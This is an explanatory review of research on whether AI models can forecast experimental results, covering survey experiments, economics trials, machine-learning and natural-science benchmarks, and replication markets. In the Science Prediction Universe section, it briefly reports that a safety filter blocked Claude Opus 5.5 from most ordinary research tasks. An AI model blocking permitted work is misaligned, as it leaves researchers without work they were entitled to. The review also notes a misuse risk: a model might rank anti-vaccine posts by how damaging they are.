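*Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action across 125 countries?* tested four models outside the US. The models predicted survey averages of what people in each country believed about other people's willingness to act on climate change. Claude's forecasts missed by 5.4 percentage points on average, Llama's by 6.7, GPT's by 13.2 and Gemini's by 15.5. Llama had a slightly higher correlation than Claude (0.51 compared with 0.47), so which model looks best depends on the score used.

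The researchers also checked whether the models were recalling figures for each country. They kept the country names but reversed the information about how willing people there were to act themselves, so that high became low. Errors rose for all four models, so the forecasts depended at least partly on this information. Claude's correlation fell to 0.24 and Llama's to 0.06. Claude may have relied more on what it already knew about the countries, which could include remembered survey results or useful general knowledge.

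None of this settles whether models can forecast treatment effects in those countries. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that there is little consensus about what would show that simulated participants are valid. It describes how researchers commonly check a model against human data in one setting, then treat its answers as interchangeable with people's in a related one. But it is hard to decide which settings count as related. Success on 70 American survey experiments is good evidence that a model can predict a 71st from the same archive, but much weaker evidence that it can predict the effects of a video campaign in another country.

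### Pilots, replications and misuse

Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined possible uses of the forecasts, including pilot testing, choosing between interventions and identifying effects that need replication. They surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks, and concluded that models can add to experimental methods.

To see how a forecast could flag an effect for replication, suppose a study reports an effect of 0.30 SD with a standard error of 0.15 SD, just enough for significance. A model's forecast, after correction for its usual exaggeration, is 0.05 SD, and such forecasts typically miss by 0.10 SD. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate weights each figure by one over its squared error:

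(0.30/0.15² + 0.05/0.10²) / (1/0.15² + 1/0.10²) ≈ 0.13 SD.

That is less than half the reported effect, so the study would be a good candidate for replication. If the corrected forecast had been 0.25 SD, the combined estimate would be about 0.27 SD, and replication would be less urgent.

The calculation works for isolated flukes, because a study's chance error is unrelated to the model's error. It fails when the model and the study share a bias. If a field has published exaggerated effects of some treatment and the model has learned from them, its forecast will agree with the next exaggerated result, so that result won't be flagged. But a real discovery that contradicts the field's expectations will be flagged.

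*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* proposes the safer approach of adding a model's predictions to data from human participants. For example, researchers can have the model predict each participant's answer from information collected before the experiment, then adjust for the prediction when comparing the groups. A correlation of 0.5 between predictions and answers reduces the variance of the estimated effect by a quarter, as much as recruiting a third more people would. If the predictions are poor, the adjustment adds little precision, but random assignment still protects the estimate from the model's biases.

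Useful forecasts can also help people do harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a Covid vaccine. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone pick the most damaging ones from an existing set. This requires only ranking the posts correctly, so a model could do it even if it exaggerated the effect sizes.

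## How well do models forecast economics trials and AI experiments they cannot have read about?

GPT-4 ranked the effects of survey experiments roughly correctly but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, tested newer models on economics trials on topics such as AI tutoring, property tax appeals, HIV medication and nursing home admissions. The models read each trial's registration or analysis plan and forecast the effects directly, instead of simulating respondents. On papers released after its knowledge cutoff, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 39% lower than a simple baseline's, and its forecasts were only slightly too large.

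### From registered plans to scored forecasts

Vivalt took the plans from the American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials and from the Open Science Framework, and searched for trials whose results first became public in 2026. Of 100 candidate papers, 39 had detailed enough plans and no sign that their results had been disclosed earlier. Claude Opus 5 wrote forecasting questions from the plans and GPT-6 Astra checked them. Neither had access to the papers. One question was by how many percentage points a set of pricing schemes would change the chance that a shop visitor bought something.

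| Questions remaining | Number | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the plans | 14,103 | 39 |
| Matched to a result in the paper | 5,307 | 39 |
| Converted to standard deviations | 3,171 | 39 |
| About a treatment effect | 3,068 | 39 |
| Passed the final checks | 1,459 | 36 |
| In papers released after GPT-6 Astra's cutoff | 862 | 21 |

Most of the original questions did not match exactly one result in the papers. The final checks removed 1,549 questions that did not correspond closely enough to the matched result, for example because the paper reported a different time period. They also removed 60 questions of a type that Vivalt left out of the main analysis. Whoever checked the matches could not see the forecasts, so they could not remove a question because its forecast was inaccurate.

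### Errors and baselines

Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, which on a school test is about the distance from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. A few large misses raised the mean error to 0.098 SD. To calculate the mean squared error, Vivalt averaged within each paper and then across papers, so a paper with 300 questions counted no more than a paper with one. Astra scored 0.0213, compared with 0.0348 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.0400 for always predicting zero. Its error was therefore lower by

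1 − 0.0213/0.0348 ≈ 39% and 1 − 0.0213/0.0400 ≈ 47%.

Some of this error is sampling noise in the trials. Vivalt removes it by subtracting each result's squared standard error. This correction was possible for 538 of Astra's questions, which came from 19 papers.

| Forecast | Error, all 862 questions | Error, 538 questions | Error, 538 questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0236 | 0.0145 |
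| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0240 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0336 | 0.0245 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0414 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0474 | 0.0383 |

The correction subtracts the same 0.0091 from every row, so it reduces the best forecaster's figure by the largest proportion. On these 538 questions, it increases Astra's advantage over the average of the other papers from 43% to 55%, and its advantage over zero from 50% to 62%.

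The corrected error can be roughly converted into a sample size. A trial that divides *N* people equally between two groups has a squared standard error of about 4/*N*, which equals 0.0145 when *N* ≈ 276. On average, a forecast from Astra was therefore about as accurate as a trial with 276 participants. Vivalt asks what economists gain from studies that only modestly change what a model already predicts, and suggests that they attempt more ambitious ones. This is a fair challenge to small trials, but the square root of 0.0145 is 0.12 SD, so a forecast with a typical error could miss the entire 0.10 SD effect of the reading programme described earlier.

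The average of the other papers is an easy baseline to beat because it predicts, for example, the results of HIV programmes from those of tax appeals. A harder baseline would use earlier studies of the same intervention and outcome. Vivalt tried this on an older collection of development studies, predicting each study from the others of its kind. With the older effects rescaled to the size of the new ones, the mean squared error of these predictions was 0.0352. Astra's error was 40% lower, but with only 21 papers the difference was not significant (p = 0.12). Claude Opus 4.8, which had 32 eligible papers, had an error 32% lower than the equivalent benchmark, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Both comparisons are rough because the models and the benchmark predicted different studies.

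### Size and uncertainty

On the newest papers, the line of best fit between forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86 for both Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. A slope of 0.86 means that when one forecast was 0.10 SD higher than another, the result was about 0.09 SD higher on average. A user would need to shrink such forecasts by about a seventh, compared with half for GPT-4's survey forecasts. But every question counts equally toward these slopes, so they depend heavily on a few papers with hundreds of questions each.

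The models also gave a range for each result, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of their forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster's ranges would contain 80% of the results. Five of the six models had ranges that contained between 74.7% and 82.9%, and only GPT-5.1, at 65.3%, differed significantly from 80%.

Vivalt found that the models' errors were generally larger when their ranges were wider, so the width gives users some indication of which questions are hard. Good coverage alone would not do this, because a forecaster could achieve it by giving the same wide range every time. Users still can't tell from the width why a question is hard. The model may be unsure how the treatment works, or it may have noticed that the trial is small and the result will be noisy.

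### What the sample leaves out

Of the 39 papers, 37 reported randomised designs, and all had public registrations, which limits selective reporting. In the final sample, 33 of the 36 papers were working papers or reports, so most had not gone through journal selection. These conditions are better than those in any test that uses journal abstracts as the answer key.

But a registered trial entered the sample only if someone released its results. Franco and colleagues found that researchers never wrote up most of the null results in the programme they studied, and a sample of working papers also leaves out such results. Suppose a model forecasts an effect of 0.15 SD for each of ten trials. Six become papers, with an average effect of 0.15 SD, and four are never written up, with an average of 0.05 SD. The forecasts match the average in the six papers, but the average across all ten trials is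 0.11 SD, so the forecasts are more than a third too high.

The same thing can happen within a paper. Only 38% of the questions written from the plans had a matching result. Many of the rest probably asked about combinations of outcome and subgroup that nobody would report, but some may have asked about planned outcomes that the authors dropped after finding no effect.

Vivalt also chose registrations with detailed descriptions, and found that trials with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast, though this varied between models and types of plan. Vivalt says researchers could get better forecasts by writing fuller plans. That would work if the extra detail helps the model, but not if researchers write long plans mainly for familiar interventions, whose effects are easy to predict anyway. Testers could find out by shortening the plans and asking for new forecasts.

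Some plans included findings from pilot studies. The nursing home plan gave racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points on three measures of how homes had responded in a pilot. Three such papers supplied 611 of Astra's 862 questions, but Astra's advantage hardly changed without them. Its error was then 0.023, compared with 0.038 for predicting the average of the other papers and 0.044 for predicting zero. In any case, a researcher could legitimately give a model pilot data.

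The forecasts were not frozen, because Vivalt collected them after the papers had appeared. As safeguards, Vivalt gave the models no web access and excluded a whole paper if any of its findings had surfaced earlier in a talk, an abstract or the press. Each model still beat the average of the other papers after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those that model had forecast best. In the table above, Claude Opus 4.6 did almost as well as Astra, although its training data ended in August 2025, at least eight months before any of the 21 papers came out. Early leaks of the results are therefore unlikely to explain much of Astra's score.

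Vivalt concedes that authors could have revised a plan after seeing results. The latest plan for a trial of Khan Academy's AI tutor, for example, dates from May 2026 and included tables showing how much pupils had used the platform. Vivalt removed those tables before anyone wrote questions or made forecasts.

### How people compare

Vivalt did not ask people to forecast the same trials. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) provides the nearest evidence. It analysed all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers invite predictions of their own unfinished studies. By then, more than 4,700 people had made 53,298 forecasts on the site, and 66 of the projects had results to compare them with.

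People overestimated treatment effects on average, as GPT-4 did, but their average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect. Academics were more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in the study's field made no difference. People who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate. Vivalt's models, by contrast, tended to make smaller errors when they gave narrower ranges, though range width and a person's stated confidence are different measures.

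Some people forecast consistently well across different studies. DellaVigna and Vivalt therefore propose giving the most accurate people more weight when combining forecasts, then shrinking the result to correct for optimism. A fair comparison between models and people would use this combined forecast.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested models on 464 ordinary questions about world events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models appeared to beat the site's crowd but were significantly worse than a group of experts. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on such questions by November 2026. Most of these were specialised systems, and general-purpose models were about six months behind.

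Forecasting an effect requires comparing two futures, one with the treatment and one without, while forecasting who will win an election requires considering only one. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") than on ordinary ones. That test was about a year old when Alexander wrote, but researchers in the field still thought that AI was behind the best humans on such questions.

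Even a correct conditional forecast may not describe a causal effect. In Alexander's example, a bad economy could help the Democrats win an election and then continue after it, so a Democratic victory would predict a bad economy without causing one. Random assignment avoids this problem, so randomised trials are a good test of whether a model can predict effects, and success on election questions is no substitute for that test.

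### Which AI research idea will work better?

In AI research, a tester can often check a forecast by running the experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two competing methods and asked which would win on more benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance). They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from older papers and let it search papers from before June 2024. On 1,585 pairs that each contained at least one newer idea, it was right 77% of the time.

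GPT-4.1 without the training scored about 51%. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, but the model probably knew more than that, because they showed it each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it picked the better idea both times. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that tossing a coin for each order would score ½ × ½ = 25% under this rule. If the model picked the same idea in both orders on 80% of pairs, a score of 51% would mean that it was right on 64% of those.

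Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). The seven-pair gap could plausibly be chance, but the system was scored more strictly because only the system had to give the same answer twice.

These pairs all came from published papers, where authors usually compare a new method with older ones and report that the new one did better. A model could score well by picking whichever idea sounds like the authors' own. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy changed little when the newer idea did worse, which is evidence against the simplest version of this shortcut, always picking the newer idea.

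Wen and colleagues' test on unpublished work is more informative in principle. It used 35 ideas for prompting language models from an earlier project, about half from an AI system and half from human experts. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, and none of the ideas had appeared online. After removing ties, Wen and colleagues had 33 comparisons between a new idea and its baseline, and their forecasting system got 21 right (63.6%).

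The 95% margin on that score runs from about 47% to 78%, which includes both 50% and the system's 77% on published pairs. We would expect a lower score here if publication had made the published pairs easier, but the sample is too small to show a difference. The score also depends on how often the new ideas won. If the baselines had won 21 of the 33 comparisons, always betting against the new idea would have done just as well.

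Mule and colleagues trained a much smaller open model, with 8 billion parameters, to do this kind of task using pairs of methods from public leaderboards for language tasks. It scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On newer pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and molecular properties, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%, so the training had mostly taught it which methods tend to win on language tasks. They trained another version to explain its answers, and it sometimes justified a choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates.

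### Experiments without a publication filter

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) removed the publication filter by running the experiments themselves. Three models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight old competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine learning contests. The researchers asked for half of the changes to improve the program's score and half to worsen it, while still looking sensible. Five models then forecast the new score after each change. The analysis includes 269 of the changes, whether or not they improved the score, and excludes only those with failed runs or unusable forecasts.

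Bansal and colleagues measured each change in units of σ, the standard deviation of the changes within a competition. R² is the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes.

| Model | Direction right | R² | Forecast change per 1σ of actual change | Actual change per 1σ of forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61σ | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57σ | 0.72σ |
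| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56σ | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25σ | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21σ | 0.62σ |

The fourth column is the slope that Bansal and colleagues report. Because it is below 1 for every model, they conclude that all the models underestimate how much an idea will change the score. The apparent contrast with survey experiments, where models exaggerate effects, comes from the direction of the comparison. Even an ideal forecaster with limited information will appear to underestimate the largest outcomes, because some of them were large for reasons nobody could foresee.

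Someone deciding whether to run an experiment starts from the forecast and needs to know what will follow. The last column gives that slope, which we can work out because the two slopes multiply to R²:

0.49/0.61 ≈ 0.80.

When Claude Opus 5.5 forecast an improvement of 1σ, the actual improvement averaged about 0.80σ. By this measure, all five models exaggerated, but less than GPT-4 did on survey experiments.

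Publication bias cannot have raised these scores, since the researchers counted the failures too, and no model could have read the results. The forecasts were still informative. One proposal, for a competition to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed, added a column showing whether the giver's username was known. A giver exists only if someone gave a pizza, so the column nearly reveals the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 forecast an improvement of 2.96σ, close to the actual 2.75σ, while Kimi K3 forecast a worse score.

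The models may have known a lot about these problems, because people have discussed old Kaggle competitions online for years. Accuracy also varied widely between competitions. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts had an R² of 0.94 in the competition on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 in the one on identifying dog breeds. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so some of the unexplained variation is noise that no forecaster could have predicted. They also limited each run to 15 minutes, so they didn't test how well models forecast long, expensive training runs, where a good forecast would save the most.

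## Do models predict experiments in physics, chemistry and biology?

Models' scores look much worse in the natural sciences than in economics or survey research. *SciPredict* tested 15 models and a group of experts on 405 questions about experiments in 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. All the questions came from studies published after March 2025. The models scored between 14% and 26%, and the experts scored 20%.

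One question concerned capuchin monkeys. Researchers compared 23 white-faced capuchins with 20 brown ones. To measure social tolerance, they scattered apple pieces in a small area and counted how many animals fed there together. To measure problem-solving, they hid food in boxes that took one to three steps to open. The test-taker had to choose between four outcomes:

- the two species are equal on both measures
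- white-faced capuchins are higher on both
- white-faced capuchins are lower on both
- white-faced capuchins are more tolerant but worse at solving problems

The study found that white-faced capuchins were lower on both. Other questions asked for a number or a free-form answer. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, scored highest overall when test-takers saw only the experiment and the question.

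| Format | Questions | Experts | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 162 | 27% | 36% |
| Numerical | 112 | 9% | 13% |
| Free-form | 131 | 22% | 22% |
| All | 405 | 20% | 25% |

Guessing between four options scores 25%, so the experts did barely better than chance on the multiple-choice questions.

The free-form scores are low partly because an answer had to be right on every point. One question was how switching dopamine signals on or off in two parts of a mouse's brain would affect the loss of a learned fear. A correct answer had to include seven separate statements. A forecaster with an 80% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, would get all seven right 0.8⁷ ≈ 21% of the time. With partial credit, the experts' free-form score rises to 36% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 38%.

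The question writers set a range of acceptable answers for numerical questions, and some ranges were much narrower than others. For a question about how far the output of an optical device would drift in 16 minutes, only answers from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels counted as correct. For another, about a time constant, the acceptable range was 0.0022 ± 0.002 seconds, so the largest acceptable answer was 21 times the smallest.

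### Background facts and judged predictability

The question writers also listed background facts for each experiment. Reading these raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average and the experts' correct answers from 82 to 85. The facts helped even when they repeated what the models had already learned. Most models did worse with background notes they wrote themselves than with no notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy, for example, fell from 23% to 19%.

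Some of the benefit may come from hints, because the people who chose the facts knew the results. The notes for the capuchin question mentioned that brown capuchins and their close relatives use tools and tolerate one another while foraging. A reader of those notes has a good reason to pick the right answer without knowing anything else about monkeys.

The experts were much better at recognising which results they could predict. They rated each question from 1 (impossible to answer without running the experiment) to 5 (very feasible).

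| Experts' rating | Questions | Experts' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 3% |
| 2 | 135 | 6% |
| 3 | 49 | 12% |
| 4 | 107 | 27% |
| 5 | 49 | 76% |

With the background facts, accuracy on the top group rose to 80%. *SciPredict* concludes that the models, by contrast, were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, though its detailed results vary more. GPT-5.2 was right on 9% of the questions it rated 2 and 23% of those it rated 4. But it rated about three-quarters of all the questions 4, so its ratings would rarely help a researcher decide which forecasts to trust. The experts' ratings were a better guide even to the models' accuracy, because the models did better on the questions that experts considered predictable.

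The experts may owe some of this advantage to precedents. One question asked for a ratio that physicists had measured in collisions between gold nuclei. An expert answered 0.4, at the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40, and rated the question very feasible. The expert cited a value of about 0.4 from an earlier run of the same detector. Relying on precedent is a sensible way to forecast, and an expert who notices a close one can also tell that the question is easy. The expert referred to particular figures in older papers, which suggests that experts could look things up. The models had no web access.

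### Will the finding appear?

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on CUSP, a benchmark of 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. The natural-science events come from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI events from popular papers and leaderboards. Its questions cover whether an advance will happen, which mechanism will make it possible, when it will become public, and how a researcher could achieve it.

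One event concerned the mu opioid receptor, the protein through which morphine and fentanyl relieve pain and slow breathing. When a drug activates the receptor, a partner protein inside the cell swaps the molecule GDP for another, GTP. The swap can also run backwards, and researchers found two drugs that favour releasing GTP over binding it. In mice, one of these drugs strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without increasing fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart.

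| Question | GPT-5.4's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will a study show by December 2025 that drugs favouring GTP release strengthen pain relief without worse side effects? | No | Yes |
| Will a study show a preference for GTP release without stronger or longer pain relief? | Yes | No |
| Which approach is most likely to separate pain relief from side effects? | Drugs that produce a weaker signal | Drugs that favour GTP release |
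| When will the finding appear? | November 2029 | December 2025 |

GPT-5.4 also had to propose its own method. It suggested building a statistical model of the receptor and using that model to design new drugs.

GPT-5.4 chose the wrong mechanism here, but it chose the right one for 79% of the events after its knowledge cutoff, compared with 25% for guessing. On the yes-or-no questions, it scored 49%, and all six models did about as well as a coin toss. Their scores ranged from 45.3% to 52.6% in the paper's results table, though the paper's text gives the lowest score as 43.5%.

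Wu and colleagues point out that always answering "no" would score 57%, but comparing the models' scores with that figure may be unfair to the models. According to the results table, their scores are corrected for any tendency to favour one answer, and such a correction should lower the "always no" score to 50%.

GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on events from *before* its cutoff, some of which it had probably read about. Something else about the questions seems to make them hard, so its low score on later events is weak evidence that it cannot foresee results. Perhaps many false claims differ from the true ones only in a detail, or some of the "correct" answers are doubtful. In the opioid example, the answer to the second question is "no" because one study found stronger pain relief, but another laboratory could have tested a different drug that favours GTP release and found no such benefit.

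All six models tended to date advances too late. GPT-5.4's median error was 6.5 months and that of GPT-4o, an older model, was 26 months. Wu and colleagues interpret this as excessive caution, but CUSP includes only advances that had appeared by March 2026, which would make even a sensible forecaster's dates look too late. Suppose each of 1,000 possible advances is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and a sensible forecaster guesses five years for each. About 200 will arrive within two years. If a tester collects only those, the forecaster will have dated every one at least three years too late.

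The same choice of events explains why a very simple rule beat every model. Giving every event the average date of the events in the test would score 0.857 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with GPT-5.4's 0.270. GPT-5.4's cutoff was August 2025, so the events it had to date all fell within about seven months. A forecaster who knew that range could hardly miss by much, but the model did not have that information.

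A question with a different design gives some evidence that the models really are cautious. In April 2026, the best score on a test of computer-using AI agents was 79.6%, and the models had to forecast when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any of them predicted. But this is only one question, about AI rather than the natural sciences.

Wu and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4o on yes-or-no questions about 100 AI advances, giving both the same background material. The people answered 73% correctly and GPT-4o 52.5%. Many of the events had already happened when people answered, so some may have partly remembered the outcomes, even though they were told to skip any that seemed familiar. The comparison didn't include newer models or any natural science.

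### Predicting nature and predicting researchers

A finding can become public by a certain date only if someone looks for it in time. The probability that CUSP asks for is roughly

P(someone runs the study in time) × P(the study finds the result) × P(the result is public by the deadline).

Suppose a pharmacologist is 90% sure that a drug would strengthen pain relief in mice. If there is a 10% chance that a laboratory will test it in time, and an 80% chance that a successful result will come out before the deadline, the answer to CUSP's question is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 7%. The pharmacologist should answer "no", but would be marked wrong if the study appeared. GPT-5.4 used similar reasoning for the opioid finding. It rated the chance of that exact result appearing by December 2025 as low because the claim was new and narrow.

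A researcher deciding whether to run the experiment needs the 90% rather than the 7%. A model that was accurate about pharmacology but could not predict laboratories' plans would score badly on these questions and still be useful to that researcher. The mechanism questions are closer to what the researcher needs, because they assume the advance will happen and concern how it will work. But information about which approaches are in fashion could still raise a model's score on them.

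*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* tests whether models can predict future papers rather than experimental results. In its benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, a model reads recent papers on a machine-learning topic and proposes five research ideas. Another model then checks whether any paper from roughly the next four months matches one of them. The test covers 52 topics at 12 dates. When the models first summarized the recent papers, GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 76% of cases and Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller and older open model, had one in 95%.

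Qwen's advantage may come from its ideas being vaguer. In a separate rating of breadth, made without sight of the later papers, Qwen's ideas averaged 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 12 and GPT-4.1's averaged 3.6. Across all the rated ideas, the broadest group matched a later paper 41% of the time, compared with 21% for the narrowest. Each set of ideas had an average of 313 later papers to match, so an idea as broad as "make language models more reliable" was almost certain to match one. The paper acknowledges that its results don't show how much of Qwen's lead is due to breadth.

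CUSP's narrow claims therefore make a sensible forecaster score too low, while IdeaForecastBench's loose matching can make a vague one score too high. A match on IdeaForecastBench also doesn't show that the idea worked.

### Experiments that nobody had published

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, came closer to the researcher's question by telling AI agents exactly which experiments a laboratory had run and asking them to rank the results. In one task, the agent had to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction by yield, where the versions differed only in one additive. The agents could search the web, write programs and run simulations for up to eight hours, but were forbidden to look up the study or use its results.

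The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and averages 0 for random ones. For *n* experiments without ties, it is

1 − 6 · Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between an experiment's true and predicted rank. Suppose the true order of four yields, from lowest to highest, is A, B, C, D, and an agent answers B, C, A, D. The differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the score is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The agent has put four of the six possible pairs in the right order.

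The agents did about that well. On 100 tasks built from published papers, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.43. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.48, but it completed only 44 of the tasks because a safety filter for biological risks blocked most of the others. The weakest of the 12 models averaged 0.23. In a typical run, the agent put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

These averages do not show how predictable laboratory science is in general. Tu and colleagues left out experiments that an agent could rank just by extending a trend, such as a series of rising concentrations. They also chose most tasks partly for difficulty, judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's scores in a trial run.

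The researchers chose another 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, without using any model's scores. The tasks covered antibodies, reaction conditions and battery electrolytes. Twelve of the 13 agent set-ups (GPT-6 Astra ran at two levels of effort) ranked the results significantly better than chance. Averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.41 among set-ups that completed at least nine tasks. The agents could not have found or remembered the answers, and no journal had selected the results. Their success is therefore good evidence that models' predictions reflect something about nature as well as about papers, at least for these four series of experiments.

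The agents' accuracy depended heavily on the measurement. All 13 set-ups ranked ten battery solvents by electrical conductivity almost perfectly, with scores between 0.89 and 0.95. When they ranked eight electrolytes in the same series by the range of voltages each could withstand, scores ran from −0.55 to 0.07, and most agents did worse than chance.

The agents often made the same mistakes. On the published tasks, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. One reason is that they relied on simple trends. When experiments differed in a quantity such as temperature, a quarter of the agents' rankings rose or fell almost perfectly with it, compared with 11% of the real results. As on BrainBench, agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. (The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers had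 removed experiments that followed a simple trend.)

GPT-6 Astra also scored no better at its highest effort setting than at medium effort, although it took almost five times as long. The agents were also poor at predicting their own accuracy. In 63 reports that predicted a score, the median prediction was 0.61 and the median result was 0.49, and the predictions were almost unrelated to the results. By contrast, the ranges that models gave for economics trials were well calibrated. Tu and colleagues suggest that the agents checked how much their rankings changed when they adjusted a calculation, but not whether they had calculated the right thing.

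### Why the scores look worse than in economics

Much of the gap comes from differences in scoring. GPT-6 Astra's median error on economics trials was 0.053 SD, but under a strict pass/fail test it could score about as low as the 13% that Gemini 3 Pro scored on numerical questions. If a trial found an effect of 0.10 SD and forecasts had to be within 10% of it, only those from 0.09 to 0.11 would count as correct. About one forecast in ten would pass if Astra's errors followed a bell curve with that median, though an economist could still find the forecasts useful.

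Models' scores also depend on the form of the question. *SciPredict* rewrote its multiple-choice questions as free-form ones, and almost every model did worse, although the experiments were the same. Models averaged 81% on BrainBench, which offered only two options. GPT-6 Sol scored 83% on the non-null findings in BioStudyBench, where a correct answer needed only the right direction and significance.

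The models in the two low-scoring tests were also older. All those in *SciPredict* were from 2025 or earlier, and the newest in CUSP was GPT-5.4. In Vivalt's economics study, GPT-5.1's error was only 14% lower than the error from predicting the other papers' average effect, while GPT-6 Astra's was 39% lower. A similar improvement in the natural sciences would be unsurprising, but nobody has reported scores for late-2026 models on the same *SciPredict* questions.

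The models' age cannot be the whole explanation, because the newest ones still ranked many laboratory results poorly. Economics trials and survey experiments may be easier to predict because their results are more alike. Most of their effects are small when measured in standard deviations, so a forecast of a small effect is rarely far wrong. A chemist has no such safe guess for a reaction yield, because changing a single ingredient can move it from 5% to 95%.

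The evidence is mixed on whether some natural sciences are more predictable than others. Experts in the *SciPredict* test answered 9% of chemistry questions and 26% of physics questions correctly, and the models tested in CUSP were worse at picking mechanisms in chemistry than in biology. But Tu and colleagues found no significant difference between chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. In the electrolyte results, the same models ranked battery liquids almost perfectly on one property and no better than chance on another, which suggests that researchers should check how well a model predicts the particular quantity being measured.

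## How well do people and prediction markets foresee replications?

In 2012, psychologists began betting on which published findings in their field would replicate. Unlike in most tests of AI forecasts, every finding had already appeared in a journal, nearly always as a positive result. Forecasters therefore have to judge which claims are sound, because knowing that journals prefer positive results doesn't help them pick out the ones that will fail. People can do this moderately well, though they expect too many claims to replicate.

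### What a replication can settle

A replication is better evidence about the world than an ordinary published paper, as long as the researchers report the result whatever it is. In SCORE, reviewers approved each replication plan in advance. Tyner and colleagues found that the median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications.

A replication can fail even when the effect is real. The median replication in SCORE had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, but original effects tend to be exaggerated. With the median sample of 545 people, a true correlation of 0.25 would almost always reach significance, but a true correlation of 0.10 would do so only about 65% of the time.

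A real effect can also disappear when the setting changes. Tyner and colleagues imagine repeating a 2009 American study of political behaviour that used President Obama as an example. The replicators could keep Obama, or replace him with the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. To choose, they have to guess which features of the original study mattered.

A successful replication can mislead too, because it may repeat a flaw in the original. If the reading programme drilled pupils on the words in the reading test, a second study with the same test would find the same gain, even if the pupils read no better.

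Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful replication. Suppose a study finds an effect of 0.30 SD, and a larger replication finds 0.15 SD with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.25. The replication succeeds by the usual criterion, which requires a significant effect in the original direction, but fails if its interval must contain the original estimate. In SCORE, 49% of papers passed the usual test and 29% passed the interval test. The highest rate, 75%, came from pooling the original and new data, which is generous because the original result counts toward its own replication.

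### Bets and discussions

In a replication market, people trade contracts that pay 1 if a claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a contract costs 0.70 and a trader believes that the claim has an 80% chance of replicating. The trader's expected gain is

0.80 × 1 − 0.70 = 0.10

per contract, so it makes sense to buy. Buying pushes up the price, and the trader has no reason to continue once it reaches 0.80. Someone who thinks the chance is only 60% can bet against the claim and push the price down. Researchers read the final price as the market's probability of replication, although it also depends on how much money each trader has and is willing to risk.

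A program called a market maker usually takes the other side of each trade and sets the price by a formula. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020), in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, describe the one in SCORE's opening markets. If traders hold *y* contracts for an outcome and *n* against it, the price is

2^(*y*/100) / (2^(*y*/100) + 2^(*n*/100)).

Under this formula, moving a price from 0.70 to 0.80 takes about 78 contracts and costs about 58 points. Traders started with 100 points, so even a well-informed trader could not correct many prices alone.

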